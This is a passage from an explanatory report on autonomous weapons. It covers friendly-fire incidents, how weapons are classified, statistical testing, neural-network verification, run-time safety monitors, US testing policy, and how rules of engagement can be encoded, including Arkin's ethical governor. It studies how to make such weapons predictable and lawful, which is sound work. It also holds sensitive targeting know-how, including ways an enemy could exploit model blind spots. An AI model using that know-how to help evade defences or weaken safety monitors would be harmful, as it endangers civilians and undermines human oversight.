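The number of encounters made rare errors likely. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot units, and the board estimated that this gave millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million such observations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one fatal error would be 86%. The board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy missile site.

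Better links would help with these failures, but interacting systems can also behave in ways that none of them would alone. Suppose two hostile neighbours guard their border with interceptor drones, and each side's interceptors look like attackers to the other. The first system launches two interceptors for every approaching object, and the second launches two for every five. Each full exchange multiplies the number of objects by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so a false alarm dies out.

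If the second side then launches three for every five, the multiplier becomes 1.2, and a false alarm caused by ten birds grows to about 62 objects after ten exchanges. Both rules are simple and fixed, so an engineer could predict either system's response to any number of objects. But whether a false alarm grows depends on the product of the two ratios, and each side knows only its own.

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, describe a similar difficulty inside a single weapon. Its components are linked, so an error in one can have a "domino effect" on another, and the cause is hard to trace because the links are not always direct or linear. The paper gives no measured example. The F/A-18 shootdown comes close to one, since two simple rules together turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. But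 that accident also depended on a false track, and it isn't strong evidence that complex weapons develop behaviour of their own.

### Do the categories overlap?

Sorting the patrol drone part by part doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single part can belong to two types. "Learning" describes how developers made the software, not how it decides, so the labels cut across each other:

| How it decides | People wrote it | Training produced at least part of it |
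|---|---|---|
| Maps the situation directly to an action | Landmine, Phalanx | Policy trained by reinforcement learning |
| Compares predicted outcomes | A* route planner with a hand-made map | Planner with a learned world model |

A trained policy can therefore work much like a reflex, even though it may contain millions of learned parameters.

Specialists also disagree on where learning belongs in the classification. Boulanin and Verbruggen treat it as a way of producing software, while Lin and colleagues place it in a robot's top layer, next to planning. Russell and Norvig's learning agent can contain any of their other four kinds of agent. Conn and colleagues want to separate a function from the technique used to build it. A robot that plans its path may use a learned obstacle detector without controversy, and an anti-personnel mine raises ethical problems even though it uses no AI.

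A planner with a learned world model can be unpredictable because of both its search and its model. Search picks the plan with the highest predicted score, so it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are all really worth 0, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest predicted score will be about 65 on average. With only ten plans, it would be about 31, so comparing more plans increases the overestimate. A hand-written model with the same errors would cause the same problem, but engineers could read its equations to look for the mistake.

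Planners built on language models are harder to classify. A language model is a network trained on text to predict what comes next, and it can write a plan on request. It may write the plan without predicting and scoring alternatives, which would make it more like a reactive system with a very large learned rule. If it drafts several plans and another program scores their likely results, the combination is deliberative. Some models write a comparison of options first, but that text may not show what determined the choice. Many systems also choose words partly at random, so the same request can produce different plans.

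*Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) tested a civilian robot that used GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, to help interpret unclear requests. Some planning failures came from hallucinations, or output with no basis in fact. A check for suitable tools in the scene caught more than half of the failed cases. Asking a person for help resolved more than 40%, but a weapon with only seconds to act may be unable to get that help.

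Perception can fail in these systems too. *VLAN* (2026) tested models that navigate using images and language. The two weakest misnamed the obstacle and also failed to move correctly in 63% and 61% of runs. This doesn't prove that the first error caused the second.

The types overlap, but the classification still separates three reasons why people fail to foresee what software will do. With a written rule, usually nobody checked it against the situation that arose, as with the Tornado. With a planner, a small difference in the input, the world model or the scores can reverse the decision. With a trained network, new inputs may not resemble the ones engineers tested.

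These reasons can apply together, as they do for a planner with a learned world model. The list is therefore more useful for examining each part of a weapon than for classifying whole weapons. Even then, a part's type is only a rough guide to how hard it is to understand. A hand-written program with millions of lines may be as hard to understand as a neural network, while the airfield gun that learned a single speed limit was easy. The list also leaves out the weapon's surroundings, its operator and the connections between its parts, though other classifications cover some of these.

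### What other classifications add

The scale from automatic through automated to autonomous ranks machines by how much variation they can handle. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite the roboticist Sebastian Thrun's measure, which relates how much a robot's surroundings can vary to how long it runs between failures. A gun that works in clear weather but fails in fog would score poorly, whether it was reactive, deliberative or learning.

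Some versions of the scale include predictability in their definitions. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organizations. Under NATO's, an automated system follows set rules "to provide a predictable outcome", while an autonomous one follows an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". This wording assumes how predictable each kind of system is, which an analyst should have to find out. For example, the Patriot computer followed set rules, but its crew did not foresee that they would shoot down a friendly aircraft.

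Classifying weapons by human involvement also shows whether anyone can step in when a forecast turns out wrong. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* separates targeting systems such as Israel's Lavender, which it describes as requiring human authorization, from defensive systems such as Iron Dome, which must respond too quickly to wait for it. But a person can provide less protection than their official role suggests. A person launched the missile at the Tornado, and the Uber operator was supposed to be watching the road. The human's role can also change during a mission, which some engineers call "sliding autonomy".

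SIPRI examines each function of a system separately. Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset covered 381 military systems, 175 of them armed, and divided their autonomous functions into mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems, and monitoring their own condition. Mobility was the most common, and 277 of the 336 systems that could move had some ability to direct their own movement. An unexpected route usually matters less than an unexpected target, but the three-type classification does not distinguish between them.

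Conn and colleagues propose that developers keep a database for each weapon, listing its capabilities, the programming technique behind each capability and how each should interact with the others. This comes closest to covering errors that pass from one part of a weapon to another, but the database can include only the interactions that someone thinks of.

For Taddeo and Blanchard, a machine is autonomous if it can change its own internal states without direct intervention by another agent. Rule-based and learning systems can both qualify, but a landmine does not, because it only responds to a trigger. A further test is whether the machine can change the rules that govern those states, which they call adaptability. The table applies both tests to four weapons:

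| Weapon | Types present | Operator's role | Changes its own state? | Changes its own rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Reactive | Out of the loop | No | No |
| Phalanx | Reactive | On the loop | Yes | No |
| Patrol drone | All three | On the loop | Yes | No |
| Gun with a moving speed limit | Reactive, with in-service learning | On the loop | Yes | Depends on the description |

Taddeo and Blanchard's tests show how much a machine's response depends on the past. A machine with changing internal states may respond differently to the same input at different times, and one that changes its own rules may drift from the behaviour its developers tested. The second test also separates frozen models from those that learn in service, which the three-type classification groups together. But Phalanx and the patrol drone get the same results on both tests, although one is easier to predict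 than the other.

The result of the second test can also depend on how the same code is described. The gun changes its own rules if the moving speed limit counts as part of its firing rule, but it changes only its state if the limit counts as a stored number that a fixed formula updates.

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) object that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is not neutral. They argue that a weapon that alters itself in use almost certainly could not pass the tests the law requires, so a definition that includes this ability settles the debate in advance. But Taddeo and Blanchard write only that an autonomous weapon "may" be able to change its rules. They do require that it can change its internal states, but any tracker that updates a target's position can do that.

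Lundgren and Wood propose a short base definition that stays close to the usual one, but excludes animals and people and still covers a weapon that has temporarily broken down. Users can extend it for their own purposes by specifying the level of autonomy, whether the weapon learns in use, which of its functions are autonomous, whether it targets people or objects, and whether it moves or operates in a swarm.

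Several of these additions are relevant to broad predictability. A fixed gun that attacks only missiles can surprise its users in fewer ways than a roaming swarm that attacks people, even if both use the same kind of software. The entry for autonomy is less informative because it reads "level n" and leaves users to choose the scale. Two weapons could have the same level even if one compares predicted outcomes and the other runs a trained policy. Lundgren and Wood say their list is incomplete, so a user could add an entry for how each function decides and how its developers produced it.

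## Testing: what can be shown about each type

In *verification*, engineers check whether they built a system to its specification. In *validation*, they check whether it is fit for its intended use. If the reactive team tests its airfield gun on a friendly transport landing at 72 metres per second, and the gun fires as its specification requires, it passes verification but fails validation.

The Patriot had the same problem in 2003. Its computer applied the criteria to the Tornado as written, so further checks against the specification would probably have found nothing wrong. The British board objected to the criteria themselves, which is a matter of validation.

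### Checking every case of a written rule

Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. A test program that runs one combination per second finishes in about 17 minutes. If the gun's response depends only on those ten conditions, the team has then verified the firing logic completely.

The radar outputs numbers, so the team also has to check the step that turns a speed into a yes or a no. They can't test every speed, but the answer changes only at 50 m/s. Tests at 49.9, 50 and 50.1 m/s will catch the most likely mistake, which is a programmer writing "at least 50" where the specification has "more than 50".

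Memory makes the number of cases to test grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 possible readings, but if the response depends on the last three readings, there are more than a billion possible sequences. A short test would probably have missed the Patriot's 1991 tracking error, which grew the longer the system ran without a restart.

When there are too many combinations to run, testers can cover every combination of just a few conditions at a time. With thirty yes-or-no conditions, eight well-chosen cases can include all four combinations of answers for every pair. These cases exercise every fault that depends on one or two conditions, but they can miss a fault that depends on three. The loss of the F/A-18 involved at least three conditions: a battery in automatic mode, a launcher at ready and a false track.

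Even complete coverage shows only that the gun follows its rules. To find out whether the rules suit the airfield, the team could replay a month of recorded air traffic and count the friendly aircraft the gun would have fired at. The landing transports would appear on the first day of recordings, but the light aircraft with the failing engine might not appear in a year of them. Recordings also can't include attacks that an enemy has not thought of yet.

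### Testing a planner without checking every plan

A planner with five options at each of ten steps has 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible plans. Testers can see which plan it picks by running it once. To confirm by brute force that it picked the best one, they would have to score every plan, which takes 2.7 hours at a thousand plans per second. The result holds only for that starting situation, so if the wind changes, they have to score every plan again.

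Testers therefore rely heavily on simulation. They run the planner through thousands of invented attacks and score the results. But the simulator has to be independent of the planner's world model. The deliberative team's model left out a crosswind that could carry wreckage 100 metres towards the road. If the team copies that model's equations into its simulator, the simulated wreckage will land on the grass in every test.

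Engineers can also prove some limits on a planner's behaviour. With the team's original scores and a single object, they can show with one line of algebra that the gun never fires when the estimated chance that the object is hostile is below 82%. But the proof doesn't show that the estimate is correct, so the gun can stay within the limit and still shoot down the light aircraft, which the world model wrongly rated 90% likely to be hostile.

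A second program can also search for situations that the planner handles badly. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed one version, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2015), for software that keeps aircraft from colliding. The search program controls the simulated surroundings and uses each run to choose the next. Its score is higher when the aircraft come closer to colliding and when the events that led there are more probable. At the airfield, such a program could vary an aircraft's speed, heading and radio replies and score how close the gun comes to firing on a friendly aircraft.

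If one simulated situation in 100,000 ends with such a shot, 10,000 random runs have less than a 10% chance of including one. A directed search may find one much sooner because it can build on near misses. The team then has a specific fault to fix, though it still doesn't know how often the fault would occur in service. If the search finds nothing, the planner may be sound, or the search may have missed the fault.

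Planners that search at random need repeated runs of the same test. If a planner has a one-in-fifty chance of picking a plan that drops wreckage on the road, there is a 67% chance that no such plan will appear in twenty runs.

### How many trials a learned model needs

These methods help less with the learning team's image model, which has no list of conditions to work through, so most of the evidence has to come from testing it on many cases and counting the failures.

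If a model fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The team wants enough trials to make a clean run unlikely for a model that bad. For a confidence level *C*, the number is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and testers round the answer up. At 95% confidence, *C* is 0.95, and the formula gives these results:

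| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Accepting 90% confidence instead of 95% reduces the number of trials comparatively little. For a 1% failure rate, it falls from 299 to 230, provided no trial fails. If the team plans from the start to allow one failure, it needs 473 trials at 95% confidence.

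The 95% means that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 trials at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the model is good enough. If a team trains five models that each fail 1% of the time and tests them in turn until one passes, the chance that one will pass is about 22%. An armed force that retrains often and keeps whichever version passes runs this risk unless it takes the failed attempts into account.

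A failure rate that sounds low can still be too high in use. If 10,000 harmless objects pass an airfield in a month and its gun wrongly fires at 0.1% of them, that is ten wrong shots. To show with 95% confidence that the gun would average fewer than one a month, the team needs 29,956 trials without a wrong shot.

The formula does not depend on how the software works, so it applies to any type, though testers have better options for a short written rule. It is least useful for a gun that learns in service, because the trials cover the gun only as it was when tested. Once the gun has lowered its speed limit in response to slow drones, a clean record at the old limit is of little help in predicting its next shot.

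### Which assumptions war breaks

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent, the test cases are a fair sample of those in actual use, the failure rate stays the same, and testers notice every failure.

Poor planning can break the first assumption even in peacetime. Suppose the team flies 299 trials, 23 a day for 13 days. If the weather determines whether the model succeeds, and stays the same all day, the team has closer to 13 independent trials. Those would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 21%.

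War most undermines the assumption that trials are a fair sample of the conditions a system will meet. Distribution shift can make many trials almost irrelevant, as Shaya's tests in new scenes showed. An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the cases. Suppose the model misjudges one drone paint scheme in 200. If schemes are picked at random, it fails 0.5% of the time. An enemy who finds the bad scheme can paint every drone that way, so that the model fails every time.

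Some failures in combat also go unnoticed. After a strike on a building behind enemy lines, the attacker may never learn who was inside, so a weapon's combat record may look clean partly because nobody reported its failures.

Frequent updates undermine the assumption of a constant failure rate. Wood and Hamilton (2026) write in *Winning by the Rules* that testing a model can take longer than a supplier needs to build the next one. If one trial takes a minute, 2,995 trials take about 50 hours. They add that even small changes to the data or the training process can significantly change a model's behaviour, so testers can't assume that the old model's results apply to the new one.

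### A civilian comparison: Waymo

Driverless cars have produced far more public test evidence than any weapon. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the same statistical reasoning to calculate how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was lower.

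Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered about that distance. The company analysed more than 270 million miles through June 2026 and found that the taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so their rates can be compared fairly precisely over this many miles.

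In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The incident is compatible with the cars' good safety record, because an average over hundreds of millions of ordinary miles contains little information about how they handle an unusual closure.

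Few weapon developers can expect this much evidence. Waymo's engineers can review every trip, and hardly anyone on the road is trying to defeat the software. A weapon would have fewer trials and face a determined opponent, and many of the situations that matter most would be as unusual as the closure.

### Proofs about neural networks

*Formal verification* can cover infinitely many inputs without running each one. Engineers define a range of inputs and a property that the output must have. A program then proves that the property holds for every input in the range or finds one that violates it, though some programs may stop without an answer.

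For example, the simple image model adds up 10,000 pixels, each weighted +0.01 or −0.01, and gives the drone a score of +1. If an attacker changes each pixel by less than 1% of the brightness range, the score changes by less than 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The score stays positive, so no attack of that size can make the model call this drone harmless. The attack described earlier changed pixels by 2%, so the proof does not cover it.

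Real networks are harder to verify because many of their units have two cases: they pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. With 300 such units, the number of combinations has 91 digits. Verification programs avoid checking most of these by calculating the range of values each unit can output, but the calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. Suppose two units both output *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that treats the units separately can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1.

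In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied 45 experimental networks, each with 300 such units, for a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. They proved, for example, that within the ranges they had set, one network always advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left. For another property, their program found a counterexample, a situation in which the network gave advice it should not have given. A counterexample is also useful, because engineers can then correct the network.

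These networks had only five inputs, such as distance and speed, so people could define the right advice in numbers. Later programs can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but they typically prove that small changes to a particular image don't alter its label. Nobody can prove that a model recognizes every hostile drone, because there is no formula for "hostile drone" in terms of pixels. A proof may also not hold on the computer that runs the network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports inputs that used rounding errors to fool networks a verifier had certified as safe.

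### Monitors that hand control to a simpler system

If engineers can't verify a complex controller, they can add a simpler one as a backup. A *run-time monitor* checks the system while it operates and switches to the simple controller before the system leaves its safe limits. The engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the complex software. Sha described this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

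Suppose the patrol drone has to stay inside the airfield fence. It flies at 20 m/s, takes half a second to switch controllers, and can brake at 5 m/s². It covers 10 metres during the switch and 40 while braking, so a monitor that takes over while the drone is still more than 50 metres from the fence will keep it inside, whatever route the planner has chosen. If a tailwind raises its speed over the ground to 30 m/s, the distance grows to 105 metres. The proof is valid only if the engineers calculated the distance using the highest ground speed the drone can reach.

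The US Air Force has used similar safeguards in its best-known flights with learned software. The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The aircraft can disconnect that software and return to its ordinary controls, and safety pilots sit on board. In 2023, software trained by machine learning flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said in 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch the software off during the dogfights.

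The programme made 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time. Even if all 21 flights had tested a single version without failure, they would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 13% per flight. The flights are better evidence that engineers can safely test learned software in a well-guarded aircraft than that the software is safe by itself.

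The Air Force has since moved towards using such software outside a special test aircraft. In 2024 it began preparing ordinary F-16s for autonomy tests under a programme called VENOM. The public reports on the 2026 flights of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft describe what the drones did but give no failure rates.

Monitors work better for flight than for targeting. Sensors can measure altitude, speed and distance from a geofence, but no sensor measures whether someone is a civilian. Choosing a fallback is also harder for targeting. An aircraft can usually level off, but a gun that holds fire may let an attacking drone through.

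Monitors can also raise false alarms. If a monitor interrupts too often, its users will be tempted to weaken it, much as Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking by a second. Some monitors try to detect unfamiliar inputs instead of measuring a physical limit. Many of these are also learned models, so testers have to work out their error rates too.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy relies heavily on testing. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes testing as part of "indirect" control, which depends on how far people can trust a system's performance, whereas direct control depends on what an operator can do while the system is running. The main policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*), first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 version applies to the design, testing and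 use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not to mines.

The directive requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

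The directive's 2012 version said that testing would "ensure" these things. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted that version, calls the new wording softer in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The change weakens the requirement, but no finite series of trials could have met the old one for a learned model. The larger gap is that the directive gives no confidence level or failure rate, and both are needed to calculate how many trials are enough. It leaves the Pentagon's research and engineering chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds, and defines success as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

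Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons from this approval if they defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks, an operator supervises them, and they target objects rather than people. All three versions of the airfield gun could qualify, since the exemption depends on how a weapon is used and not on how its software decides. They would still have to meet the testing requirements. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approval, but the waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate section on testing.

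After the first operational tests, any change to a weapon must be suitably checked to ensure that its critical safety features still work. Each new "operating state" needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may mean testing the whole system again. Testing by operating state suits a Patriot, with its standby, ready and automatic modes, better than a weapon with a retrained network, because new weights can change what the weapon fires at without changing its modes. The weapon needs new approval only if its algorithms or other features "substantially differ" from the approved version, and the directive doesn't define how much difference is substantial.

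### The 2026 rewrite

The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year afterwards. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days, which officials would submit for review before any publication. It also called for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress funds it.

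The Pentagon may not have met the September deadline. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 requirements as current on 23 September, and the Congressional Research Service's undated *Defense Primer* lists January 2023 as their latest update.

The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but this competes with its call for "robust" AI, which it defines as AI that maintains its performance even outside intended conditions. That standard is demanding for a learned model, since most test results apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

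A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how he would prevent friendly fire if the rewrite shortened testing. He warns that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Random trials are poor protection against this, because the enemy would look for a case that testers missed. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the directive's reviews, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how it responds in practice.

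### Are there enough testers?

*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office (USD(R&E)), says that many AI systems are difficult to test comprehensively and that the methods and tools needed to do so are still emerging.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's general testing policies also needed revision to support its own plans for faster testing. One recommendation was to involve testers when officials first plan how to buy a weapon, including in decisions about access to its "digital twin", a computer model of the system. The Pentagon agreed, and GAO reported that it was planning the revisions as of March 2026.

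As of February 2026, the Pentagon's independent test office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes on one fast track for fielding weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The count includes ordinary weapons as well as autonomous ones, and the other 95 or so may still have been tested, because the military services also run their own tests.

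GAO looked more closely at AI in a separate review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that three of the ten officials GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage and were not weapons. But without monitoring, nobody may notice when conditions no longer match those in the tests. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which helps teach staff the guidelines, had filled three of its ten posts.

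Wood and Hamilton propose to save time by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies that want them, so review runs alongside development. This could reveal problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix, and let companies collect the right evidence from the start. The proposal would not reduce the number of trials a new model needs.

The pressure for speed now extends to weapons like the airfield gun. In November 2026, Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy process for approving counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

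Britain's main guidance is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, dated November 2024. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarizes its standard as "appropriate human oversight". Like America's "sufficient confidence", this gives testers no target failure rate. JSP 936 also covers AI rather than autonomy, so it might not apply to a gun with three hand-written firing conditions, even though such a gun can shoot down a friendly transport. Britain has no obvious public equivalent of GAO's figures on staff and programmes, so it is hard to judge whether British testers have the capacity to apply the guidance.

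## Rules of engagement and limits on use

The airfield's commander orders, "Engage only drones that are attacking the airfield, and not when civilians are nearby." A human gun crew could ask about unclear cases as they came up, but an autonomous gun can't, so each of the three teams has to define "attacking" and "nearby" before anyone activates it.

Orders of this kind are rules of engagement, and they can be stricter than the law. Wood (2026) explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law permits some attacks that the attacker knows will harm civilians, if the target is military and the harm is proportionate and as low as possible. The airfield order forbids some shots that the law would allow.

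### Measurable conditions for the reactive gun

The reactive team needs a measurable test for each word in the rules. Its test for "attacking" already requires that the object be inside the defended zone and closing on the runway at more than 50 m/s. The team could also require that the object has not answered the IFF query and that its path crosses the runway.

These conditions describe how attackers usually fly, but they can't establish intent. A drone flying along the runway to photograph it meets all of them, while one circling a kilometre away to direct artillery fire does not, because it isn't closing. The commander may want the gun to shoot at the drone directing fire and not at the one taking photographs. The ICRC sees the same difficulty with objects that are lawful targets only because of what the enemy plans to do with them. The signs of such plans depend on context, and a target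 profile can't list them all.

"Nearby" can be written as a distance, but the right distance depends on the drone's height, because wreckage keeps moving forward as it falls. Suppose the team forbids firing when the camera detects a person or vehicle within 300 metres of the point below the drone. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at 70 m/s when it is hit lands about 450 metres further on from a height of 200 metres, and about 220 metres further on from 50 metres. The 300-metre limit is too short in the first case and longer than necessary in the second.

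A 500-metre rule would cover both, but up to a kilometre of the public road would then be within 500 metres of a drone flying above it. A car travelling at 20 m/s takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre, so with one car a minute, evenly spaced, the gun would have to hold fire five-sixths of the time. An attacker who noticed this would fly in along the road. The camera can't show who is in a car or whether anyone is inside a house, so the team has to treat every vehicle as civilian and leave people indoors out of the rule.

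### A penalty or a hard constraint?

The deliberative gun predicts where wreckage will land, so its team can count a person as "nearby" if the wreckage might hit them. The team can then use a penalty to discourage shots when anyone is nearby, or a hard constraint to forbid them.

The earlier example had a drone over the road that was 95% likely to be hostile, with a 25% chance that its wreckage would hit a car. With a penalty of 400 for hitting a car, firing scored −25 and the gun waited. Now suppose the drone is heading for a fully fuelled transport aircraft, and the team has set the value of stopping it at 1,000 instead of 100:

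0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 400 − 0.25 × 400 = 830

The gun fires because the value of the target outweighs the penalty, which is still in the formula. If the team raises the penalty for hitting a car to 4,000, the score drops to −70 and the gun waits again until an even more valuable aircraft is at risk.

A hard constraint removes forbidden actions before the software compares scores:

choose the action with the highest EV(a) among those where P(civilian harm | a) ≤ ε

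Here ε is the highest risk to civilians that the team will accept. If ε is 1%, the gun can't take the shot over the car, whether stopping the drone is worth 100 points or a million. This limit is closer to what the commander ordered.

But ε can't be zero, because no prediction rules out harm completely, so a limit of zero would stop the gun from ever firing. Limiting the risk of each shot also doesn't limit the total risk. After 100 shots that each carry a 1% risk, the chance that at least one has harmed a civilian is 63%. The constraint is also rigid. With a 1% limit, the gun holds fire if a shot carries a 1.1% risk of injuring a driver, even when the drone is about to hit a hangar with fifty people inside. The risk estimate also depends on the world model, so it leaves out any car the model has missed.

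The law's own test of proportionality combines a limit with a trade-off. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write it as a formula in which an attack is lawful if

expected civilian harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p

The threshold *p* is fixed, but the permitted harm grows with the advantage. If *p* is 0.5, an advantage of 10 allows harm of 5, and an advantage of 100 allows harm of 50.

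Kwik and colleagues' formula for minimizing harm picks the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. That makes sense when the options offer about the same advantage, but otherwise the formula can favor a more harmful attack. For example, it would choose an attack with harm of 10 and an advantage of 200 over one with harm of 1 and an advantage of 10. Kwik and colleagues present their design as exploratory and leave open whether anyone could build it. They also acknowledge that harm and advantage are hard to quantify.

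### Training examples or a separate rule layer

A team building a learning system could have officers label recorded scenes "fire" or "hold fire" and train a model on the labels. Nobody would then have to define "attacking", but the officers would still have to agree on what counts as attacking. If one officer labels a drone taking photographs "fire" and another labels it "hold fire", both labels affect the model's parameters, and a reviewer can't find the disagreement by inspecting the parameters.

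If a road is busy by day and almost empty at night, a model trained to hold fire when cars are nearby might learn to hold fire in daylight instead of detecting cars. It would do well on recordings with the same pattern, but it would fire over a lone car at night.

Changing the order is also slow. If the commander decides that the gun should shoot at circling drones too, the team has to relabel the recordings, then retrain and retest the model.

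A separate rule layer avoids much of this. The learned model only labels what is in view, such as "drone" or "car", and hand-written rules apply the order. Kwik and colleagues propose a similar hybrid, with learned components to handle a complex battlefield and explicit rules so that people can inspect the decision. The team can change the order without retraining the model, but it still has to define "attacking" and "nearby". The rules also can't protect anyone the model fails to detect.

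### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known rule layer is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech designed with funding from the US Army. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within its speed limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and designers can add it to a planner or to a purely reactive system.

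When the robot proposes a lethal action, the governor first checks whether the certainty of the target identification meets a threshold that the operators set before the mission. Next, it checks a list of prohibitions, any one of which can block the attack. Those from the law of war are in a long-term memory that nobody can change without two-key permission, while the rules of engagement for the mission are in a short-term memory. The governor then checks whether at least one rule requires the attack. Finally, it searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if that harm is still too great for the target's importance.

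Arkin's group tried this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because a rule barred strikes near cultural landmarks, including cemeteries. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could have killed the people in the taxi.

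A prohibition protected the hospital, but the taxi counted only in the estimate of civilian harm, which the convoy's importance could outweigh. If a programmer had entered the airfield commander's order as a prohibition, it would have protected the taxi too. The programmer would have had to choose a distance for "nearby", as someone had to for "near cultural landmarks".

The simulated drone had already identified its targets correctly, so these scenarios tested only the governor's logic. The main objection concerns identification. According to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), no such mechanism can supply the human judgment that the law requires. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier has to understand what the person intends, which the group thinks a robot could not do. The objection has less force at the airfield, where the targets are machines,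 but it still applies to deciding what counts as "attacking".

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, also finds the steam-engine comparison dangerously misleading, in part because an engine's owner normally wants it to run at a safe speed, while an army may want an attack that its governor would block. The design lets operators override constraints, so the protection depends on who is allowed to do so.

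Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, replies that a robot does not need a person's full moral abilities and only has to follow the law better than human soldiers do in narrow, well-defined situations. He thinks this is possible because a robot does not get angry or afraid, and can hold fire when it is unsure, since it does not have to protect itself. He expects robots to reach this standard, but "not soon and not easily". He says reliable target recognition is still unsolved, and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

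This reply turns the dispute into a comparison of error rates, which a simulation with perfect target recognition can't settle. Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, agrees in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that narrow settings could make it much easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. But he rejects the idea that doing better than people is enough, because it relies on a disputed moral theory that judges acts essentially by their results. According to *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the system.

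### Limits on target, area, time and surroundings

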